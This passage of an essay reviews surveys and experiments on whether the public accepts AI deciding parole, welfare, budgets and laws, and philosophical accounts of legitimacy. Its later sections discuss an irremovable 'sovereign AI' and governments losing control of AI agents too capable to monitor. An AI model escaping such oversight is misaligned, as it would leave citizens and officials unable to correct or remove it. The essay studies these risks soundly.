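The last three studies tried to make the computer more acceptable. In one, 100 people chose who should decide on the surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. This fits the view that people want AI to advise but not to rule, although about a third did not want it involved at all.

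In the final study, a higher success rate made participants much more likely to choose a computer over a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Other participants read about only one of the two and rated it, and for them the higher success rate had no detectable effect. The computer with the 95% success rate scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for an average doctor.

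Polls about government by AI usually resemble the first version, since they ask people to compare AI with politicians or officials. But a person who receives a letter from a benefits system sees only the system's decision. Support in polls may therefore overstate how acceptable the same people would find an AI that decided their claim.

Every decision in these studies was a moral one, a limitation that their title obscures, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion might extend to other decisions. In Bambauer and Risch's experiment, 65% of Americans preferred a human when everything else was equal, and none of the four situations was as grave as a drone strike, so some preference for human deciders is probably general. The fact that 93% chose the equally accurate doctor suggests that the preference is much stronger for life-and-death decisions, though the two studies differed in too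 many ways to measure by how much.

### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people believe moral decisions require a mind and see machines as having only part of one. They divide the mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and compassion. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and a human committee 3.88. For experience, they rated the computer 1.20, close to the lowest possible score, and the committee 3.70.

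To estimate how much these perceptions matter, the researchers compared the human and the machine again, holding the ratings of their minds constant. The gap in permissibility shrank from 1.6 points to about 0.6 for parole. For the failed drone strike, it shrank from 1.3 points to about 0.2, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who hates the idea of a computer granting parole may mark it down on everything, including its ability to think. Bigman and Gray avoided this problem in a further study by randomly varying the description of a human officer. Participants thought it more permissible for him to order the strike when he was described as having a greater capacity to think (3.27 against 2.71) or to feel (3.24 against 2.76). So perceived mind does affect whom people will allow to decide, at least among humans.

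In the equivalent test on a machine, participants heard the hospital computer speak either in a flat voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying it had them. The expressive voice raised the computer's score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed how permissible participants found it for the computer to make the decision. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which would cancel any gain. The score of 1.95 may also have been too low to matter, since the doctor in the other studies scored about 4.

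Participants in the 2018 parole study read about a "super computer" and saw a picture of one, whereas people today can discuss a parole case with a chatbot that answers fluently and sounds sympathetic. If the aversion to machines making moral decisions depends on how much mind people perceive in them, some of it may have faded. Researchers should repeat the original studies with a current language model as the decider.

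The closest recent work, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), is about moral advice and reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected an AI adviser to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by its total consequences even if somebody suffers for the greater good, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the researchers concluded that trust depends on the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses as well as its accuracy. People may therefore reject an AI even when it only advises. A patient might welcome a computer's estimate of surgical risk, but not its opinion on whether to sacrifice one patient for five.

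The absence of a mind is only one possible objection. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) points to two others in earlier research, which would remain even if the machine seemed to have feelings. People think past data are a poor guide because each moral case is unique, and they want somebody to be accountable when the stakes are high.

### Tasks that seem measurable

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a preference for human deciders over algorithms that perform as well or better. The evidence that it is universal is weak. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment in estimating and forecasting. They also point out that other researchers cite an influential paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it studied how people react after seeing an algorithm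 make a mistake.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue in *Let the Machine Decide* that people trust algorithms with tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts and distrust them with tasks that seem open to interpretation. They base this on six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one experiment, they advertised financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. People were about equally likely to click on the human's and the algorithm's ads for financial advice, but much less likely to click on the algorithm's ads for dating advice than on the human's.

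How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it called "objective, quantifiable data" the best way to choose whom to date than when it was neutral. In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. Some read that numerical indicators drive share prices, and others that feelings and intuition do. The second group relied on the algorithm less, unless they had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

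Clicking on an advertisement is a very small commitment, and people may click out of curiosity. But the effect would be worrying if it carried over to government, because an agency could make an AI more acceptable by saying that it calculates each family's "need score", even if officials had argued for months over what counts as need. Fewer people might then notice that, although the calculation is objective, the choice of what to calculate is as contentious as before.

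The distinction between objective and subjective tasks also differs from the distinction between technical and moral ones. Choosing a romantic partner is subjective, but few people would call it a moral question. Parole is a moral matter, but it partly involves forecasting whether someone will commit another crime, and researchers can check that forecast. Some evidence fits neither distinction well. In a redistribution experiment by Chugunova and Luhan, for example, most participants preferred an algorithm to a person for dividing up money.

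### The freedom to depart from a rule

Two laboratory experiments in early 2020 tested a different explanation, that people want somebody who can make an exception. The participants were students at a technical university. Some of them, the workers, earned money in teams of two by dragging sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint, at 10 cents per slider. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen member of each team. If the lucky worker had placed 20 sliders and the other five, the team had €4.50 to share. Whether the lucky worker deserved the extra €2 is a moral question, on which the students could reasonably disagree.

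Other students acted as deciders. Before the work began, each voted for one of six rules for sharing the money, based on principles such as equal shares, merit and winner takes all, and the computer drew one vote at random. The workers did not know which rule had won. They could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it, or take whichever option the computer gave them for free.

In the first experiment the choice was between a computer that applied the rule automatically and a human who would see both workers' results and could switch to another rule. The human earned €10 either way. In the second experiment the human could still switch but would lose the whole €10 by doing so.

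| Workers' choice | Human free to switch rules | Human who loses €10 by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the human | 33 | 8 |
| Paid for the computer | 11 | 11 |
| Did not pay | 16 | 39 |

The computer was equally popular in both experiments, while the human lost three-quarters of his support once he had a strong reason to stick to the rule. The workers seem to have valued a human's freedom to depart from the rule. If they had valued a human's presence for its own sake, many should have paid for the human in both experiments.

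On its own, this is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's account, because the human who would lose €10 was as able to think and feel as the one who wouldn't. The two accounts are compatible if people care about minds mainly because only a mind can recognise when a rule shouldn't apply. An official who has to follow the rule in every case doesn't need compassion, so a machine might do the job just as well.

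Only five of the 35 deciders changed the rule, including four of the 20 who could do so for free, and all five returned to the rule they had originally voted for. The workers may have hoped for mercy, but most of those who paid for discretion got a person who did what the computer would have done. Green's research, by contrast, covers judges who do override algorithms, and he thinks this usually makes their decisions worse.

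The samples were small, and the workers were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. A worker's refusal to pay shows only that the choice was worth less than 10 cents to them. Most importantly, workers couldn't choose a computer that was free to switch rules. That option would have seemed odd in 2020, but a language model can now identify unusual circumstances in a claimant's letter and propose an exception. People might value discretion from any source or only from another person, and these experiments don't show which.

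### Sentences and laws

In its ninth Global Dialogue, CIP told participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Correcting for acquiescence using Krosnick's figure of 10% would lower these results only to about 67% and 62%.

These answers seem to conflict with Bigman and Gray's finding that 72% of participants chose the more accurate computer in a matter of life and death. The most likely reason is that "accurate" has a clear meaning in surgery but not in sentencing. Everyone wants the child to walk again, so a success rate measures how often a decider reaches that goal. Two judges can agree on every fact about a burglary and still disagree on whether the burglar deserves one year or three, and no later event will show who was right.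 Participants who were told that the AI was more accurate may therefore have found little meaning in the claim, or taken it to imply that someone had already settled what a just sentence is.

CIP concludes that people want AI involved less as the stakes rise. Stakes probably matter, and Castelo and colleagues also found that people relied on algorithms less for consequential tasks. But stakes alone do not explain why slightly more of CIP's participants ruled out AI for setting a criminal sentence than for making the rules everyone lives under, since the rules affect far more people. The result also counts against the idea that people will let AI apply rules but not write them, because a judge who sets a sentence is formally applying a law somebody else wrote. It makes more sense if people think that a person facing punishment should have another person consider the particular case.

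The results leave more room for AI than the headline numbers suggest. About 34% of participants stopped short of saying that AI should never make the rules, close to the 36.6% who agreed that it could make better decisions than their elected representatives. If these are mostly the same people, those who believe in AI's competence may also be open to AI lawmakers, and most of those who ruled out AI lawmakers did not think AI would decide better in the first place. CIP could check this by reporting how answers to the two questions overlap.

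### A welfare rule, applied and written

Suppose a state pays housing support to every household with an income below $1,500 a month. To decide an ordinary claim, a clerk adds up the household's payslips and compares the total with $1,500. Two careful clerks should get the same answer, and a third can check it. This task is technical, and an AI doing it would be closer to the compliance role that *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* contrasts with moral decision-making.

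Whoever writes the rule has to choose the $1,500 cutoff. Suppose the state can spend $6 million a month, and that 10,000 households have less than $1,000 while another 10,000 have between $1,000 and $1,500. It can give each household in the poorer group $600, or give all 20,000 households $300 each. An AI might accurately forecast how many evictions each policy would prevent and how many children would change schools. But it could not determine from the data how to weigh more help for the poorest households against withholding help from the slightly less poor.

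Existing evidence loosely supports the expectation that people accept AI more readily in technical decisions than in moral ones. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research by Arnesen and colleagues in which people viewed AI more favourably in welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than in parole decisions. Haesevoets and colleagues found British respondents less willing to give AI weight in ideologically charged decisions than in others. However, IE University's 2021 poll found no majority for AI over a human, even for welfare payments.

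Two other tasks in the same office are harder to classify. One is deciding awkward cases. Suppose a claimant's income reaches $1,520 in one month, $20 over the limit, because her employer paid some wages late. A strict reading of the rule leaves her with nothing, but a clerk with discretion might ignore the extra $20. Deciding her case still means applying the rule, but the slider workers paid to have a human decide in this kind of situation.

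The other is the fraud check. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and an AI gives each claim a risk score. With a strict cut-off, investigators look at 50 fraudulent claims and 200 honest ones. With a looser one, they look at 80 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones. The looser cut-off catches 30 more frauds by investigating 700 more honest people, or about 23 for each extra fraud caught. Choosing the cut-off settles how much suspicion honest claimants should put up with, though it looks like a software adjustment. If Castelo and colleagues are right, the public would accept an AI in this role fairly easily, because the choice is expressed as a number.

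### An experiment on the housing rule

A survey experiment could settle most of the disagreement by keeping the subject the same and changing only the task. About 2,000 people would each read one of four descriptions, in which either an official or an AI applies the housing rule to ordinary claims, or either an official or an AI writes it. They would then rate how acceptable the arrangement is from 1 to 5. If *H* is the average rating for the human and *A* the average for the AI, the result that matters is

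*D* = (*H* − *A* for writing the rule) − (*H* − *A* for applying it)

If people dislike being subject to AI in general, they will rate it lower by the same amount for both tasks, and *D* will be about zero. If they object only to AI making moral decisions, the gap for applying the rule will be near zero and *D* will be large. With 500 people per group, and answers as spread out as in Bigman and Gray's studies, chance would normally move *D* by no more than about 0.2 points. All four descriptions would need to include the same right of appeal, since otherwise people might reject the AI that writes rules because it sounds harder to overrule.

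More groups could cover the awkward case, with an AI that must follow the rule in one version and may make exceptions in the other. This would add the option missing from the slider experiments. Comparing a plain formula with a language model that explains its reasons to the claimant would show how much it still matters whether people see the system as having a mind.

Researchers could tell half of the people who read about an AI writing the rule that it "calculates the optimal threshold". If that phrase removed much of the objection, whether people saw the decision as moral or technical would depend heavily on who described it. A ministry could then win public approval for handing a contested decision to an AI simply by describing it as a calculation.

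## Whether good results make rule by AI legitimate

Suppose that after ten years, fewer families have lost their homes under the AI's housing rule than under any rule parliament wrote, at the same cost. Some people who objected at the start may now accept the system because it works. Others may welcome the result but still object that nobody asked them, and want a vote on the next rule.

If most people are like the second group, the belief that AI would decide better is weak evidence that people would be willing to live under its rule, however many hold that belief. If most are like the first group, the present majorities against AI rulers may only doubt that AI would govern well, and a good record could remove that doubt.

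### Input, output and throughput

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support, which he called inputs, and turns out decisions, which he called outputs. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf turned these terms into two ways of justifying a government. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, matches input legitimacy to Abraham Lincoln's government "of the people" and "by the people", and output legitimacy to his government "for the people".

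Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, argues that a government has to justify itself when it acts against the preferences or interests of those affected. It can tell them that the decision followed from what citizens collectively want (an input argument) or that it serves an interest they share with everyone else (an output argument). He adds that in a democratic state both arguments rest on institutions that keep the rulers directly or indirectly dependent on the ruled. On this account, an AI that nobody could remove would lack both input and output legitimacy, even if it governed well. Survey researchers usually leave out this requirement that rulers depend on the ruled, and measure output legitimacy as people's opinion of the results.

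Schmidt, who teaches at Boston University, thought that input and output legitimacy left out what happens between the two. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy and described it as government *with* the people, adding to Lincoln's "of", "by" and "for". It depends on whether officials work efficiently, answer for what they do, let citizens see how they decide, and listen to organised groups. She later argued in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) that throughput cannot replace the other two but that no government can do without it.

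To see how the three differ, suppose a country's reservoirs run low and it has to cut water use by a fifth. A plan puts most of the cut on farms in the south so that the cities keep their supply. The farmers will ask why they should obey.

If parliament made the plan, its claim to legitimacy rests mainly on input. The farmers had votes and representatives, were outvoted, and can campaign to reverse the plan. The hearings and recorded votes add throughput legitimacy, though the decisive bargain may have been made in private.

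If a water agency made the plan, the farmers did not elect the engineers behind it and have only an indirect say, through the parliament that set up the agency and can change its powers. The agency can still consult the farmers, publish its reasons and defend the plan in court, which gives it some throughput legitimacy. But its main claim to legitimacy is that its engineers know how to maintain the water supply.

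If an AI made the same plan, its legitimacy would depend even more on output. It might forecast rainfall and demand better than the agency. Its throughput legitimacy would be mixed. It could treat identical farms alike and log every step, but a farmer might not understand the log and would have no official to question. It would have input legitimacy only to the extent that citizens had chosen its goals or could change them.

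### An experiment on the EU budget

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, tested all three kinds of legitimacy on one decision, how the EU divides its annual budget. Their 572 participants came from a German panel of unpaid volunteers and took part online in April 2019. Nearly 60% had tertiary education, so they do not represent Germans as a whole. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the real EU budget and read about 250 words on how the EU decides it. Only the closing paragraph differed between three randomly assigned groups:

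- Humans alone (182 people): the European Commission drafts the budget, and the national governments and the European Parliament debate it and amend it.
- AI alone (204 people): computers at the EU's Court of Auditors collect all available data, and an AI calculates the "optimal" division within a few hours. The Court audits the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.
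- AI and humans (186 people): the AI makes the same calculation, but the politicians debate its proposal and change it where necessary.

Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. The statements on input legitimacy were about whether people like them could take part in the process and influence it. Those on throughput legitimacy were about how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Output legitimacy had two measures. One was whether participants thought the process would achieve four EU goals, such as better transport links and environmental protection. The other was whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it.

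| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Humans alone | AI and humans | AI alone | Gap between humans alone and AI alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Throughput | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 | 0.37 |
| Output: reaches its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 | 0.21 |
| Output: accepts the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 | 0.46 |

The AI deciding alone scored lower than the politicians on every measure. Starke and Lünich had expected it to win on output, since many people think of algorithms as objective and accurate. The wording also favoured the AI, because it described the AI's results as optimal and based on all available data.

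Participants marked the AI down least on its expected results and more than twice as much on acceptance of the decision. If they had cared only about results, they should have marked it down by similar amounts on both. All three groups saw the same budget, so participants were not objecting to how it divided the money.

Adding the debate among politicians reversed most of the loss in throughput and output legitimacy but less than half of the loss in input legitimacy. On input, the shared process still scored clearly lower than the politicians alone. Participants thought the shared process was almost as automated as the AI deciding alone (4.16 against 4.52 out of 5), yet they found it about as fair as the politicians' own process and its decision about as acceptable. With fewer than 200 people in each of the shared-process and politicians-only groups, the experiment could easily have missed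 a loss of less than about 0.3 standard deviations. The debate may have helped because people value the chance to contest a decision, or because they trust politicians to catch the AI's mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons, and only the first would still be an objection to rule by AI if its results were proven to be good.

Starke and Lünich conclude that the public may reject even an AI that produces high-quality decisions. That is plausible, but their participants never saw any results. They only read a promise that a hypothetical AI's budget would be optimal. The experiment therefore shows how people judge an AI with no record, and a record might change their judgement. The AI also did not act entirely alone, because its budget still needed two signatures from human officials, though the text did not say whether they could refuse.

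Participants rated their input low even for the elected politicians, at 1.90 out of 5, but found the politicians' decision fairly acceptable. People evidently accept some decisions without feeling that they had much say, which gives some support to instrumentalists, who justify rulers by their results.

In the later German experiment on wind turbines, by Lünich and colleagues, the politicians' AI took account of data on how far local people accepted turbines. In the version without AI, a citizens' council chose the sites before officials approved them. Participants rated citizens' say at about 3.0 out of 5 with the council and 2.8 with the AI. Germany does not routinely use such councils to plan wind farms, so the comparison favored the human process and the gap cannot be attributed to AI alone. It does suggest that people see a difference between a system that collects their opinions and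 a meeting in which some of them speak.

### What people think democracy is for

Whether citizens would accept an AI for its results may depend on what they want from democracy. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 from a representative online panel about their views on democracy and on AI in government. The survey predates ChatGPT. Respondents read a short introduction to AI, with examples from outside politics, and then rated six uses from 1 to 5, bearing in mind that the technology would probably improve.

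The more authority a use gave to AI, the less support it had. Routine tasks, one of two uses in administration, were the only use to score above the midpoint. Support was lower for AI helping ministries prepare decisions and helping members of parliament make them. It was very low for AI making decisions in place of politicians or standing for election, with only about 10% of respondents at or above the midpoint. In IE University's 2021 poll, by contrast, 46% of Germans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, though that question also included making parliament smaller.

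He also measured how strongly respondents held five ideas of democracy. The table shows how each idea was related to support for AI replacing politicians among people who were otherwise similar, including in their general attitude to AI.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing opinions, and a continuing chance to challenge decisions | Lower |
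| Populist | A government that carries out the people's one true will | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best decision | No clear difference |
| Majoritarian | A government that follows public opinion closely and treats all preferences as equally valid | Higher |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with governing and leave citizens alone | Higher |

The liberal idea had the strongest link. For administration and for assisting politicians, however, none of the five ideas made much difference, but general optimism about AI did. A believer in liberal democracy can support using AI to help draft laws but oppose letting it pass them. König concludes that supporters of AI rule accept whatever works, provided it meets citizens' demands.

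The technocratic result is surprising because people who want experts to find the best decision would seem likely to support an AI meant to do the same. König suggests that they picture human experts. If so, people may treat AI as an expert when it gives advice, but not as the kind of expert they would put in charge.

König concludes that support for AI is not an expression of discontent. People satisfied with democracy were slightly less favourable to AI replacing politicians, but he found no clear link with feeling alienated from politics. The attitudes and traits he measured accounted for 41% of the variation in support for AI in administration and only 16% for AI replacing politicians. His results are correlations from a single country. They can't show that a commitment to liberal democracy makes people reject AI rule, though he argues that this is more likely than the reverse, since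 people usually form their ideas of democracy long before they have a view on AI in government.

### The case for judging rulers by results

Instrumentalists hold that authority is justified by its results. Richard Arneson, in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), argues that democracy deserves support only if it produces morally better results over time than the alternatives. He sees a vote as a small share of power over other people's lives, and holds that nobody has a basic right to such power. If the AI's water plan prevents deaths that parliament's plan would have allowed, defenders of rule by AI can argue that the voters lost nothing worth those lives.

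Joseph Raz offers a related defence in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by using their own judgement. For example, a farmer has reason to save water but cannot work out how much every other farmer will use. On this account, the AI has a claim to her obedience if obeying it would lead her to share the water more fairly and safely. But Raz adds that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

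Instrumentalism is less favourable to an AI ruler than it first appears, because results include the results of failure. Suppose that parliament's plans are worth 8 points a year to the public and the AI's are worth 10, but that each year there is a 2% chance that the AI goes wrong for good and its plans become worthless. If nobody can remove it, its expected value in year *n* is

10 × 0.98ⁿ

The AI's expected value falls below parliament's 8 points in the twelfth year, and after 22 years its expected total is lower too. If people can go back to parliament the year after a failure, the expected value stays above 8 every year. So an instrumentalist who is unsure that the AI will stay reliable has a strong reason to want a human override. Instrumentalists and their opponents disagree only about an AI whose reliability is beyond serious doubt.

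### Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues against what he calls "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. He divides the case for it into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which decisions those are, and that those people should therefore rule. He is willing to grant the first two but denies that the third follows from them. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but that gives her no right to perform it against the patient's will. Estlund calls inferring power from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

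In his view, power over other people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. Even if they agree on a test, the people who pass it may share some bias that the test does not detect. Similarly, an AI might forecast rainfall and crop losses better than any human and still have learned to favor cities over farms, which nobody thought to check for. A farmer who suspects this has a reasonable objection to being governed by it, even if the AI is in fact unbiased.

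Defenders of AI can reply that its record is easier to check than a sage's wisdom. Although that is a good answer for a technical question, such as how much water remains in the reservoirs, it does little to settle the moral question of who should go without water.

A more general objection is that every form of government, including democracy, has people who reject it. Estlund therefore has to say whose objections count as reasonable, and an instrumentalist may suspect him of drawing the line to favor democracy. An objection to AI rule based on how films portray AI might not count as reasonable, but one based on wanting laws made by people who have to obey them probably would.

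Estlund thinks that results still matter. Tossing a coin would be as fair as voting, so fairness alone cannot explain why people should obey a vote and not a coin. He argues that part of the reason is that democratic procedures do better than chance at reaching good decisions. Results therefore help to choose among arrangements that all reasonable people could accept. By this reasoning, an AI that advised parliament well would strengthen parliament's claim to obedience, but it would have no such claim if it ruled alone.

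### Why removal and understanding matter

For proceduralists, authority depends on how a government makes decisions and on whether citizens can challenge and replace it. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares an uncontrolled ruler with a kindly master. A slave whose master never gives an unwelcome order is still a slave, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Citizens under a sovereign AI would be in the same position even if it never made a bad decision.

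König summarises a second argument, by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. An AI finds the best way to reach a goal set for it, whereas democratic politics is partly about working out what the goals should be. In a drought, people may start by asking how to save the most water and end up debating whether the country should grow crops that need a lot of it. If an AI's plan is by definition the best one, that debate seems pointless.

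John Danaher extends Estlund's worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean governance that algorithms organise and constrain, which can include systems where officials still sign the decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that officials and citizens can do neither when they rely on algorithms too complex to follow. He considers resisting such systems, but that would mean giving up real benefits. He also considers accommodating them, for example by having humans review them, but this may fail as the systems become harder to understand. He doubts that either approach would work without sacrificing other things people value. Cavaliere and Romeo are more optimistic in *From Poisons to Antidotes*, arguing that algorithmic decision-making can be compatible with democracy and could even help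 to counter populist rhetoric.

Judges and central bankers pose a problem for proceduralists, since voters can't remove them, yet most people accept their authority. The usual reply, from Scharpf, is that rulers can depend on the ruled indirectly. Elected politicians appoint these officials and can change the laws they work under. An AI under a similar law would satisfy many proceduralists on this point, though not Danaher if nobody could follow its reasoning.

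### Why high ratings are not consent

A person can rate a past decision highly without consenting to a ruler, which would mean accepting decisions she hasn't seen, including some that will go against her. Haesevoets and colleagues found that British respondents rated AI higher on output legitimacy than on the other kinds, but a respondent can give that rating without promising to obey. Even the statement "I accept the decision" in the EU budget study concerned one budget, and some participants may have meant only that they would put up with it.

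Most survey respondents also lose nothing from the decisions they are asked to rate. A city resident who approves of the AI's water plan keeps her supply, while the farmer who would lose water has to be convinced. An average rating can hide such objections. If 90% of people rate a plan at 4 and the 10% who are worse off under it rate it at 1, the average is still fairly high, at 3.7. Scharpf regards legitimacy as a relation between rulers and ruled, and connects it with whether people refrain from disobedience and violent protest. By that standard, the plan's legitimacy depends on whether the 10% accept it.

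Support that rests on results can also disappear quickly. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57% to 33% between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises, while distrust rose from 32% to 57%. An elected government that fails can lose office, and voters may still support elections afterward. An AI whose only claim to rule was its record would have no other basis for support after a bad drought, and if it were sovereign, it would go on ruling without that support.

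### What would show that results can win consent

A survey experiment could at least give people a record to judge. Participants would read that either parliament or an AI had managed the country's water for ten years, and had done it well or badly. Half would read that the plans had mostly harmed people like them, and half that the plans had mostly benefited them. Before seeing the next plan, everyone would say whether they would accept it as binding. The most informative comparison is between an AI with a good record and a parliament with a bad one, among participants told that people like them had mostly been harmed. If they would still rather obey the parliament, good results are unlikely to persuade people to accept rule by AI. If they prefer the AI, Starke and Lünich's participants may mostly have been reacting to a system that had not yet shown good results.

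Real use would provide stronger evidence. A region could let an AI allocate water for four years, publish the results, and then vote on whether to continue. Researchers would interview the same residents before the trial, during it and after a bad year. If good results lead people to accept rule by AI, support should rise among farmers as well as city residents, and most of it should remain after one failure. Farmers should also obey the water limits with no more inspections than were needed under the water agency.

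Such a trial could show that people will renew the authority of an AI they can dismiss. It could not show this for a sovereign AI, because there would be no second vote. A large majority might still freely choose a sovereign AI after decades of excellent results, and an instrumentalist could call that consent. But people who came of age afterwards would live under the AI without having voted on it, and a proceduralist would say they had not consented.

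## What naming errors and loss of control does to support

Most of the polls that found high support for government by AI, including the one by Rasmussen Reports, didn't mention anything that could go wrong. Sceptics expect support to fall sharply once people read about errors and loss of control. Supporters of government by AI can reply that everyone knows computers make mistakes, and that officials would look worse too if pollsters described their failings in detail. Experiments can test whether describing the drawbacks reduces support, but the results depend heavily on how researchers describe both AI and officials.

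Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran the most direct test in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. People in the UK read about human officials, about the benefits of AI in public offices, or about its benefits and a drawback. Those who read only about the benefits trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, and those who also read about a drawback trusted it less than either group.

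### Principals and agents

Wuttke and colleagues drew on principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation, to choose the drawbacks. In this theory, a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can't watch him all day or judge the wiring, so she has to infer from the results whether he did the job properly. It helps if she can inspect the work, dismiss him, or complain to somebody who can make him put it right.

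In a democracy, voters are the ultimate principals. They delegate to politicians, who delegate to officials, who may now delegate to an AI. Principal-agent theory normally assumes that agents look after their own interests, as a builder does when he saves money on cable. An AI can cause the same problem without having interests, because biased data, a design error or a badly specified goal can make its decisions depart from what the government wanted.

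The theory also assumes that the principal can set the terms and end the arrangement. A government that buys AI may have to accept the vendor's terms, and may no longer have the staff to do the work without it. Wuttke and colleagues add a dilemma that Kenneth Abbott and other political scientists have described. Principals want capable agents, but an agent far more capable than its principal is hard to monitor or overrule. If that is right, an office may lose control of its AI system partly because the system is so capable.

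From this theory the researchers take three ways in which delegation to AI can go wrong:

- Assessability is poor when nobody can see how the AI reaches its decisions. A benefits office has this problem if its staff can't explain why the system rejected a claim.
- Dependency sets in when the government can no longer take the task back, for example because it has dismissed the people who knew how to do it.
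- Contestability is poor when a person cannot effectively challenge a decision and get it changed.

Dependency and contestability both concern whether people can override AI. A government that depends on AI cannot stop using it, and a citizen without a working appeal cannot reverse even one of its decisions.

Other scholars have since applied the same theory to AI and democracy. Sandri and Novelli treat both AI systems and the companies that provide them as agents, and use the theory to find where democratic control is most likely to break down. *Principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* (2026) describes how delegation can drift from its purpose and create accountability gaps, where nobody clearly has to answer for what goes wrong. Both works are theoretical, so neither measures whether the public would mind.

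### Tax returns, welfare claims and bail

Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, in a sample that resembled the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. They excluded three who failed both attention checks. Each person read three short descriptions in random order, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail, and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each. The software randomly picked one of five versions of each description. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, an AI did most of it and brought benefits such as faster decisions and lower costs. The other three repeated the benefits, and each added a paragraph about one problem, either poor assessability, dependency or poor contestability.

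After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
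| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Efficient AI raised both trust and the sense of lost control, since a person can feel better governed and less in charge at the same time. The researchers say the sense of lost control rose in all three areas, but in welfare the increase was only 0.23 points and could be due to chance.

The answers about how much AI the state should use are harder to interpret. Among people who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about AI's benefits. Among those who also read about a drawback, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. But the starting point changed from version to version. Someone who wants "less AI" after reading about an office that has dismissed most of its staff may still want much more of it than someone who wants "more AI" after reading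 about officials checking forms by hand. Wuttke and colleagues think the drop from 45.4% to 23% occurred mostly because the AI in the description already met people's demand. Likewise, the 65.6% to 70.5% wanted less AI than in a description where the system had escaped control, but not necessarily none.

Wuttke and colleagues report the same figure, 45.4%, for two results. Among people who read about human officials, it is both the share who wanted more AI and the share who felt a lack of control, meaning that they scored above the midpoint of that scale. In the dependency version, 81.6% felt a lack of control. The tables contain none of these percentages, but they allow a rough check. The estimates for the separate subjects imply that about 45% wanted more AI after reading about tax officials, 55% after welfare officials and 32% after judges, an average of 44%. For the sense of lost control,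 the average of 4.14 and the spread of the answers imply that about 47% were above the midpoint, and the same method gives about 81% for the dependency version. Both uses of 45.4% are therefore plausible, and the repetition may be a coincidence. If one of them is a copying error, the correct figure is probably close to 45.4%.

### What respondents read

The researchers compared a faulty AI with officials they also described as flawed. Tax officials found routine checks tedious, sometimes made mistakes and were slow to pay refunds. Welfare claims took four to six weeks, or several months in a recession, and different officials interpreted the rules differently. Tired or biased judges treated similar defendants unequally.

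However, the officials were described as slow and inconsistent, while the AI was described as beyond anybody's control. No respondent read about officials who give no reasons, an agency that can't replace its contractor or an appeal that takes a year, although offices without AI can have these faults too. The experiment therefore can't show whether people object to losing control to an AI in particular or to any office they cannot challenge.

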